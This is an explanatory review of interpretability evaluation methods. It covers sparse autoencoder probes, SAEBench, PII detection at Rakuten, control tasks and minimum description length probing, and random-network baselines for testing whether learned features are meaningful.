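An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature didn't fit even the training data well. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data well and worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

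Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes performed worse than probes trained on the original activations, by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would therefore have made the reconstruction error look almost harmless.

The team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and also cited negative results from other groups and known defects of SAEs. It kept SAEs for tasks where it still considered them useful, such as debugging datasets.

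Smith and colleagues were less sure why the SAE probes had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also have represented accidental patterns as well as it did relevant ones, so that a sparse probe was no more likely to select the relevant ones. They guessed that several of these explanations were partly right. Learning concepts badly or missing them would be a flaw in the SAE as a description of the model. But if harmful intent isn't one of Gemma's concepts, even a perfect SAE might have failed.

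### Replies to the DeepMind results

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher and SAEBench co-author, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. In Marks's view, sparse probes might generalise no better than dense ones even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into understandable features, with nothing missing.

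A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a gap implied a failure to find the right concepts. Harmful intent might not have been a real concept for the model, or the SAEs might have been poor. Either way, they argued, SAEs that people justify on practical grounds should work on tasks people care about. This is a reasonable defence of the decision to change priorities, but it doesn't address Marks's point about decomposition, because it leaves open whether the SAE or the label was at fault. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their study, where even the model's true features might have given a probe only a mild advantage.

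Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features. Suppose a classifier learns to predict professions from biographies in which everyone in one profession is a man and everyone in the other is a woman. Someone could read the feature descriptions and remove the gender features, without any labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Marks and colleagues had done this in earlier work. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies worked well, so the task had been easier than it seemed.

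Another commenter imagined that the model has a concept of "schmarmful intent" that has a 0.98 correlation with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. An SAE that found this concept would be right about the model but could still lose to a linear probe, which learns the benchmark's definition directly from the labels. When the probe scores 0.999, even a small difference in definition is enough for the SAE to lose. The commenter compared the model to foreign troops whose idea of honour differs slightly from their general's, and whose behaviour he can predict better if he understands their idea. The commenter therefore suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of how a person would label the request.

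### When a feature and a label disagree

One task in the datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after they translated the texts into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French. This counts as a failure to generalise on the benchmark, but the feature may still describe Gemma accurately, since a model trained largely on English could well have a separate unit for the English phrase.

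Some of a feature's apparent errors can be errors in the dataset's labels, as happened with a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but had an AUROC of only 0.76, and many of the sentences on which it conflicted with the labels did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to relabel 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for 25% of them. On those sentences, the feature matched the majority label considerably more often than logistic regression did. However, this comparison favours any classifier that follows the original labels less closely, and the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences.

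A high score can be just as misleading. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one feature identified the AI text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in this dataset more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. The feature may represent punctuation well, but its success at this task came from how the files were prepared. Another feature, described as responding to strings of numbers, had an AUROC of 0.78 at identifying headlines from Barack Obama's presidency.

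A feature's description can also be wrong. One feature detected places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Its predictive success was useful for correcting the label, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the feature to reason about Italy.

### SAEBench and how far its scores agree

A feature can thus fail one benchmark for reasons that have little to do with the model, which is one reason to use several. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, a set of eight measurements, and applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. It measures reconstruction, the quality of automatic labels, how well features match known concepts, and how well they separate different concepts. For example, one test swaps features between "Paris" and "Tokyo" to check whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that its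 people speak French.

The reconstruction score involves the rest of the model as well. Karvonen and colleagues replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction error, $H^*$ is its error when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is its error when zeros replace them. A score of 1 means the reconstruction did not increase the error. The score covers all the features together, so it can't show that any one of them is a real unit.

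The sparse-probing score is closer to the studies of external prediction. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five collections of text, with labels such as a person's profession, the language of a document or the topic of a news story. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues:

1. run 4,000 training texts through the model and the SAE, using at most 128 tokens of each;
2. average each feature's strength over the tokens of a text;
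3. select the feature whose average differs most between positive and negative texts;
4. fit a logistic regression to that one feature and measure its accuracy on 1,000 other texts.

They repeat this with two and five features but focus on the one-feature result. A high score means that a person looking for "nurse" could probably find a single feature that detects it. The procedure does not run the layers above the SAE.

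Every SAE beat a baseline that applied the same procedure to single entries of the residual stream and scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. This baseline is weak because an entry seldom represents a single concept. The SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range, and Korznikov and colleagues report that dictionaries with random features can match trained SAEs on sparse probing.

Different SAEs often do best on different measurements. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, did best on five of the eight measurements despite slightly worse reconstruction. The oldest design was worst at reconstruction but did best at one-feature probing when it had more than 200 features active at a time.

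*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured the disagreement with rank correlations, which are 1 when two measurements put the SAEs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.44 for four SAEs with large differences in design and 0.08 for four similar SAEs. Developers usually compare similar SAEs, so which one they consider better could depend on the benchmark they choose. Two of the measurements could give an SAE lower scores the longer it trained. The most reliable measurement was a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues.

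Chanin also tested sparse probing on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. For 35 SAEs trained on these activations, he compared the probing scores with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. When each label recorded whether one true feature was active, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 for one-feature probes and 0.76 for four-feature probes. So success at detecting labels can be evidence of a more faithful dictionary.

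The conditions were favourable, though, because the labels were themselves true features. Chanin also used combinations of features as labels, and the correlations stayed positive, but a human label might not correspond to any simple combination of a real language model's features. Even in the favourable case, accuracy was weaker evidence when the task was too easy. With 16 features, almost every trained SAE detected the label with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Near-perfect accuracy was about as likely for the worse dictionaries as for the better ones, so it gave little evidence of which were better.

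### Personal data at Rakuten

SAE probes have also done well in commercial use. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire, which sells interpretability services, wrote the account with Rakuten staff. For privacy reasons, they trained the probes on synthetic messages, but the probes had to work on real messages in English and Japanese.

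The system runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and applies a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 features to a middle layer. A classifier then predicts whether each token is part of a piece of personal data. On real messages, probes on the SAE features detected more of the personal data than probes on the original activations. Their performance also dropped less between synthetic and real text, and Rakuten adopted them.

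Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from Kantamneni's and Smith's. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts they studied. The task concerned single tokens rather than whole prompts. The SAE was smaller relative to the model's activations, so it may have split fewer concepts into fragments. Much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. In a separate test on English alone, the SAE probes lost their advantage.

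The type of classifier may matter too. Goodfire used a random forest on the SAE features and XGBoost, a related method, on the activations, because it found that these worked best for each. Both methods build decision trees, which usually split the data on one input at a time, so they are sensitive to the choice of coordinates in a way that a linear probe is not. If one SAE feature responds to surnames, the SAE features suit a decision tree much better than single entries of the residual stream do. The result is some evidence that the SAE's coordinates are more convenient for this task than the original ones. Other coordinates might be equally convenient, and the model might not use any of them.

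The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96%, against 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find personal data. (F1 combines the share of personal data found with the share of detections that are correct.) This shows that the activations contained information that prompting failed to elicit. But the probe had learned from labelled examples, and an SAE was not needed to improve on prompting. A smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task equalled the SAE probe when a detection had to match the exact boundaries of the personal data, and beat it when a partial match was enough.

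Goodfire's case for the probes is largely practical. A company already running the small model can add a probe for another kind of data at almost no cost. Goodfire's probe was 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompting larger models that did about as well. A company that wants to filter out phone numbers can accept this argument without any view about how Llama represents them.

### Finding patterns nobody has labelled

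In all these tests, someone chose the label beforehand. Peng and colleagues argue that this explains most of the negative results. When a researcher already knows the concept and has labelled examples, a supervised probe is the natural tool. SAEs are more useful when the researcher knows the outcome, such as how many people click on a headline, but not which concepts predict it.

Movva and colleagues published HypotheSAEs, a method designed for this case, in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps. First, an SAE turns each document's embedding (a list of numbers that summarises its content) into feature strengths. A statistical method such as the lasso then selects the features that best predict the outcome. Finally, a language model compares documents that strongly activate each selected feature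 with documents that don't activate it at all, and describes the difference in words. For headlines, the method might produce the hypothesis that mentioning a protest attracts more clicks.

Peng and colleagues report that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than selecting entries of the embeddings directly, prompting a language model or using older methods such as topic models. People also rated the hypotheses as more helpful. (Movva co-wrote both papers.) The comparison supports the claim that SAE features are easier to turn into hypotheses than the alternatives, which could be true even if the features don't match anything in the model that produced the embeddings.

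A feature may still predict clicks only because it is common in some section of a newspaper, much as a brain-scan feature may predict dementia only because it tracks age. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* lets researchers specify such variables in advance and account for them when selecting features. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which concerns economics research, proposes generating and testing many hypotheses together. It notes that the SAE can learn its concepts from a separate collection of text. The researcher then hasn't shaped the concepts to fit the outcome, but testing thousands of them still requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

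Other researchers have applied the approach to text written by AI. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAE features to find cues that distinguish AI-generated text, and reports that the cues make strong classifiers. Because the cues are named, a reader could notice if one of them was only a habit of ending files with a full stop. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for differences between models' answers. One of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 asks users for additional context more often than GPT-5 does. Neel Nanda, who worked on both of the negative probing studies, co-wrote this paper.

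SAEs may not be the best tool even for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found the punctuation problem with an SAE, but later reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where it responded most strongly. They think SAEs still have an advantage when several patterns matter, because a single probe combines them into one direction. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, one commenter compared SAEs to clustering algorithms and doubted that they generate better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to a model's activations.

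Smith and colleagues used their SAE in this way before running their main test. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such differences, which probably helped the linear probe as well. They add that an SAE for Gemma 2 could find such problems in data meant for a larger network, because the aim is to learn about the dataset, not the network processing it.

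## Control tasks, in which probes learn random labels

Every probe in these benchmarks learned from labelled examples, and a probe with enough weights can learn almost any labels. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the activations may represent the grammatical difference, or they may only identify the word, with the probe having learned from its examples that "creditor" is a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the probe again on random labels to measure how well it can do by memorising. Researchers still use the method, often in altered forms.

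### How a control task works

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang:

1. gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn in the proportions in which the tags occur in the real data;
2. put that tag on every occurrence of the word, in the training text and the test text alike;
3. trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags;
4. subtracted its test accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on real tags.

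They called the difference selectivity. Two short test sentences, "The bank files claims" and "The files name the bank", might have these labels:

| Word | The | bank | files | claims | The | files | name | the | bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | verb | noun | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Random tag | verb | adjective | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun | verb | adjective |

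In the real task, "files" is a verb in one sentence and a noun in the other, so the probe needs information about the context. In the control task, "files" is labeled a determiner in both sentences, which can't be predicted from grammar. The probe has to identify the word from the activations and output the tag assigned to it in training. For a word that never appeared in training, it can do no better than chance on the random tag. If the probe gets eight of the nine real tags right and five of the nine random ones, its selectivity is 89% − 56%, or 33 percentage points.

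Hewitt and Liang used 45 tags and the first contextual layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it was far better at memorising random ones. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 removed much of its ability to memorise and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably help.

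The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second contextual layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity rose to 31.4 because its accuracy on random tags fell to 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses word identity to guess the tag, and that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore have little to do with how well it represents grammar.

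### What high selectivity rules out

High selectivity rules out the possibility that a probe succeeds only by memorising an arbitrary label for each word. The linear probe could memorise many of these labels, but not enough to explain its 97.2% accuracy. Barez and colleagues make the stronger claim that high selectivity means the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That claim is fair if "genuinely encodes" means only that the activations make the real labels easier to learn than arbitrary ones.

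The model may still not use a property that a probe can read. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models that were asked how often a letter occurs in a word. Probes could read the count from the middle of the network, but the last layers lowered the probability of the right answer, and one model mostly answered 1 regardless of the word. A control task wouldn't have revealed this, because control tasks don't involve the later layers or the output.

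The input alone may also be enough to produce a gap between accuracy on real and random labels. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes on representations of two countries' names to predict whether the countries share a border. With BERT's activations, accuracy was 86% on real labels and 51% on shuffled ones. With Word2Vec, which gives each word the same vector in every context, it was 85% and 49%. Since the gap is about as large with Word2Vec, it can't be evidence of anything BERT does with a sentence.

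Random labels also don't expose a probe that relies on a property correlated with its target. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) finds that probes rely on a nuisance variable whenever it correlates with the target in their training data. Randomising the labels also removes their correlation with the nuisance variable, so the control probe can't use it.

Selectivity can't identify the model's own units either. Rotating the activations in any way doesn't change how well a linear probe with unrestricted weights can learn real or random labels, so its selectivity stays the same. Selectivity could even be low for SAE features that match the model's own units. If a dictionary has one feature for "bankruptcy" and another for "creditor", a probe can learn random labels for those words very easily, which lowers selectivity, even though the model might represent the words separately.

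### Should a probe be bad at memorising?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction that control tasks are meant to test, between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. They hold that the two are the same in information-theoretic terms, and they recommend using the most accurate probe available.

They also object that control tasks lack the ambiguity of real language. Each word keeps one label, so "love" can be a noun or a verb but never both. The best solution to such a task is a lookup table with no trained weights, which returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. If 3% of the words in the test text were new and the most common label covered 15% of those, the table would be right about 97.5% of the time. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues question why that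 is desirable, since people memorise a lot when they learn a language.

That last argument seems weak when the aim is to learn about a network. If the probe's weights contain the list of labels, its success shows only that the network's activations identify the current word. Harding and Hewitt et al. argued in different ways for a broader case for simple probes, that later layers can more readily use information in a simple format. Pimentel et al. accept that simple probes may reveal this.

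The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the larger probe often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Cara Operations Co.", as plural. They suspected that it was combining separate signs of plurality and of being a name into a distinction that ELMo doesn't make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe is more accurate overall, so it misreads the representation less. That reply is weak, because the larger probe's overall accuracy is 97.3% and the smaller probe's is 97.2%.

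The two approaches may be similar in practice. Pimentel and colleagues measure information gain, or how much more the activations reveal about the tags than a baseline such as a static embedding does. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a result that selectivity and information gain have closely related estimation errors when both use cross-entropy, the average negative log probability assigned to the correct label. Under idealised assumptions about the random labels, the two measures are equivalent.

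### Random labels and the trained network

Hewitt and Liang wrote that, by construction, only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a counterexample in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained 200 vectors to put in front of the text, instead of training a classifier on GPT-2's activations. They left GPT-2's weights unchanged and had the model produce the tag as its next token. They also repeated the control task on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

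| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Random tags, GPT-2 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 7.66% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 35.76% |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods. Yet without a trained network, it learned almost nothing beyond always guessing the most common random tag, which would have scored 6.58%. Its 74.48% accuracy with the trained GPT-2 must therefore have depended heavily on what GPT-2 had learned, even though GPT-2 had never seen the random tags. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe.

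This undermines the claim that control accuracy measures the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang had themselves relied on the representation's role when they explained the difference between ELMo's layers. The result matters less for comparisons between probes of the same kind on the same activations. But a change in selectivity from one layer, model or dictionary to another is ambiguous, because the property may have become easier to decode or the word's identity may have become harder to decode.

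### Measuring effort instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without compression, and both of them train the same probe on it. Alice then uses the probe to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

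$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j \in B_i} \big[-\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j)\big]$$

where $B_i$ is block $i$ of $S$, $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $K$ is the number of possible labels. The last term contains $p_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$, the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the correct label $y_j$ when it sees the activations $x_j$. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe finds it early and the rest of the message is short. Random labels need a long message because the probe has to learn each word separately. In another version of the method, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, so a complicated probe costs more.

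On ELMo's static word layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which makes selectivity negative. The description length was still much shorter for the real tags, at 173,000 bits against 302,000. On the first contextual layer, it was 96,000 bits against 515,000. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes on the word layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real ones.

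Researchers who use description length therefore don't need to search for a suitably weak probe. But it still measures only the relationship between activations and labels. A static embedding that puts nouns near other nouns would also give a short description length.

### Current uses, and what shuffling can show

Some researchers now treat selectivity as the standard measure of whether a property is decodable. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to track twelve properties through the training of two small models. For the properties that were statistics of word pairs, they gave each pair its own random value as the control.

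Other researchers use selectivity to reject false positives. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe put the correct colour of an object among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time for one model. The probe reached 88.2% on the control task, so the first score is not good evidence that it had found colour information in the model.

Word-level controls don't suit every task. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built one such control for part-of-speech tagging in six languages, but not for classifying news articles by topic. Articles seldom repeat, so memorising their labels would not help the probe.

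Many studies instead shuffle the labels among the examples, which is a different test. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-way classification in thirteen models. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled labels, about what guessing would give. Even a probe that memorised its training set perfectly would score at chance here, because shuffled training labels carry no information about the test set, so the result doesn't show that the probe is bad at memorising. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random letter. This resembles the original method, but if each question appears only once, as the study's cross-validation suggests, the probe can again only guess on the control task, and selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus 25%.

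Shuffling the labels helps detect estimation errors. Researchers can repeat the whole analysis on many shuffled copies of the data and count how often chance produces a score as high as the real one. They must also repeat any feature selection on each copy, because the best of 100,000 features may fit even shuffled labels well.

Shuffling labels can't rule out confounding. *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) describes a network that predicted people's scores on a mental rotation test from brain scans. When the scores were shuffled, it failed to predict those of new people. The paper concludes that the network's success reflects "genuine neuroanatomical signal, rather than artifact, memorization, or spurious correlations". But shuffling would also break the link between the scores and any confounder, so a network that estimated age from the scans and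 guessed the score from age would have passed the same test.

### Controls that preserve a suspected shortcut

A shuffle is more informative if it leaves a possible shortcut in place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes to track a quantity that changes along a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The control swapped whole series of labels between sequences, so the labels were still as predictable from position as before. Control probes did no better than was possible from position alone, which was 50% for odd or even, while the real probes were almost perfect.

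Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) developed this idea further in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They gave two models questions from 25 reasoning tasks. Each model answered once after writing out its reasoning (a chain of thought) and once directly. They copied the activations at one token of the reasoning into the direct run and recorded whether the model then answered correctly. They then trained a linear probe to predict this result from the copied activations and tested it on questions it hadn't seen in training.

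Activations from early in the reasoning are labeled successful more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating the position. The origin control follows Hewitt and Liang's design, with positions in place of words. It gives each position in the chain one fixed random label and keeps the overall success rate the same. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves that position's success rate but randomizes which questions succeed.

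| Labels | AUROC, LLaMA 3.1 8B | Selectivity | AUROC, Qwen 2.5 7B | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | | 0.796 | |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.284 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that a probe can partly memorise an arbitrary label for each position. The within-position control is more relevant to the suspected shortcut. Probes scored low on it, so the real success rates at each position explain little of their performance. Each of the 50 probes, one for each combination of task and model, scored higher on its real task than on this control.

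Question difficulty is another possible shortcut. The within-position control moves labels between questions, which breaks the link between the labels and how easy each question is, so a probe that merely recognised easy questions could beat the control. Shuffling the labels within each question's own chain would test for this.

### Control tasks for returns and diagnoses

These designs can be adapted to outcomes outside the model. Liétard and colleagues did this when they predicted the coordinates and populations of cities and countries. They shuffled the targets ten times and, because these were regressions, reported

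$$\text{probe error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on real targets}}{\text{error on shuffled targets}}$$

A value of 0 means no improvement on the control, and 1 means perfect prediction. The ratio can mislead when the control probe's error is unusually high. In linear predictions of countries' populations, GPT-2 had the largest error on the real targets of the six models but also the best error reduction, 0.372, because its error on shuffled targets was so high.

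In the stock-return forecasts of Chen and colleagues, companies are the closest equivalent of words. One could randomly assign "rise" or "fall" to each company, put that label on all its news alerts, train the same regression on earlier years and test it on later ones. A high score would show that the features identify the company and that the regression can memorize a label for each. The real forecast might then depend mostly on which companies did well in the training years and little on the news.

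Subtracting the two accuracies would make no sense here, because the random labels are perfectly consistent and returns are mostly noise. A control accuracy of 80% against a real accuracy of 51% wouldn't make the forecast worthless. A within-company control avoids the problem by shuffling each company's returns among its own alerts, separately in the training and test periods. Every company keeps its average return in each period, but the link between an alert and the return that followed it disappears. If a portfolio built from the shuffled returns had a Sharpe ratio close to the real one, knowing the company would be enough to explain the forecast. A much lower ratio would mean the particular alert mattered.

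Shuffling returns among the companies in the news on the same day should remove all profit except what arises by chance. Consistent profits over many shuffles would indicate a fault in the procedure. If the ranking were repeated on each shuffled dataset, this test could measure how much Chen and colleagues' ten-feature portfolio gained from a ranking that used later years' returns.

For diagnoses, one could randomly label each hospital "diseased" or "healthy", train a probe on those labels, and test it on other patients from the same hospitals. With only two hospitals, the task amounts to telling them apart. A high score would show that the features identify the hospital, perhaps through its scanner. The diagnostic probe could then be using differences between hospitals to predict disease, but the score wouldn't show that it does.

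A within-hospital control, which shuffles the diagnoses among each hospital's patients, measures the damage more directly. In the earlier example of the specialist centre and the screening clinic, the feature that detects only the scanner has the same AUROC, 0.77, on the real and shuffled diagnoses, because shuffling doesn't change the number of diseased scans at each site. Its selectivity is therefore zero. A feature that detects the disease within each site would predict the real diagnoses better than the shuffled ones, so its selectivity would be positive.

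If patients contribute several scans each, assigning each patient a random label also tests whether scans of the same patient are in both the training and test sets. If the researchers have kept each patient's scans in a single set, the probe's test score should be close to chance. A score well above chance would reveal that the sets share patients, because the probe can then predict a label from features that identify the patient.

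## Random networks, random dictionaries and planted features

A control task randomises the labels and leaves the network and the SAE unchanged. Researchers can also randomise the network's weights, or parts of the SAE, and see whether the usual tests still give high scores. Or they can build artificial activations from features they chose and check whether an SAE finds them. In each case they know the right answer in advance, which nobody does for a real language model.

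### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model;
- the model at "step 0", before any training;
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
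- a similar random model that kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token;
- a noise control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers instead of an embedding every time a token appeared.

In the noise control, the word "bankruptcy" has a different vector each time it occurs, so the features should have no describable meaning.

A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE. Heap and colleagues scored the labels mainly by "fuzzing". They highlighted some tokens in a passage, and a language model judged from the label whether those tokens activated the feature. On the largest Pythia model, the AUROC for the trained network overlapped with those for the random networks, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The random networks scored relatively low at the smallest size, but their gap with the trained network narrowed as the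 models grew. Explained variance was also closer between the trained and random networks than between either and the noise control. Loss recovered is uninformative here, because a random network predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

The networks did differ in how many tokens their features responded to. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and added up its strength on each distinct token. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the total, the entropy is

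$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks, it was generally lower, and features in later layers were no more complex than those in earlier ones.

One feature from the step-0 model was most active on the token "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics running shoes. Such a feature is easy to label because it detects a single token. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well. High entropy alone isn't enough to identify these features, because the meaningless features in the noise control had high entropy too.

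A random network could therefore easily have a feature for the token "bankruptcy". The feature would get a good label score and predict a fall in the retailer's share price, even though the network had learned nothing. A feature that also responded to "insolvent" and "Chapter 11" would be much harder to get without training.

Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores don't reveal anything extra that SAEs may find in trained models. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the result, one commenter reports that several interpretability researchers, including Marks, considered it valid but partly a product of the automatic labelling procedure. That fits the "trainers" example, because the procedure doesn't give a feature a higher score for being more abstract.

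### How sparse structure survives random weights

A simple calculation shows why an SAE might find features in a random network. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, most entries of $z$ are zero and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

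The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the strengths $z$ are the same, so they are still sparse. If one entry of $z$ records that the token is "bankruptcy", an SAE trained on the output can still find that entry.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLU and trained SAEs on the output. These SAEs needed relatively few active features to reach a given accuracy, even when the input was Gaussian noise with no sparse structure. Random networks may therefore create apparent sparsity as well as preserve sparsity already in the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in their Pythia results.

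They also point out that the SAE may not be making a mistake. A random network does preserve the identity of its tokens, and a feature for "trainers" may describe that accurately. A feature can thus be faithful to a network without reflecting something the network learned. A researcher who wants to know how a model learned about insolvency during training needs features that do both.

In chess, by contrast, an earlier study that Heap and colleagues cite found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because a rare word such as "serendipitous" is also a meaningful unit. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, is a useful concept in chess but needn't be rare in the data, so a random network may have no such structure to preserve. The medical images that Wesp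 and colleagues used seem closer to chess, since no single pixel can identify a liver the way a single token can name a disease, and their SAEs identified anatomy much less accurately on a random network than on a trained one.

### A hypothesis test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. In its version of the salmon scan, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT with random weights, then correlated the main directions of variation at each layer with whether the review was positive. As with the salmon, some correlations were significant at the 5% level but wouldn't be after correcting for the number of tests. The harder cases are results far above chance that random networks can still match.

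The test has three steps:

1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Make $B$ copies of the network with random weights and repeat the whole analysis on each, which gives scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
3. Calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Here, # is the number of random networks that did at least as well as the trained one. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, however few random networks there are. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

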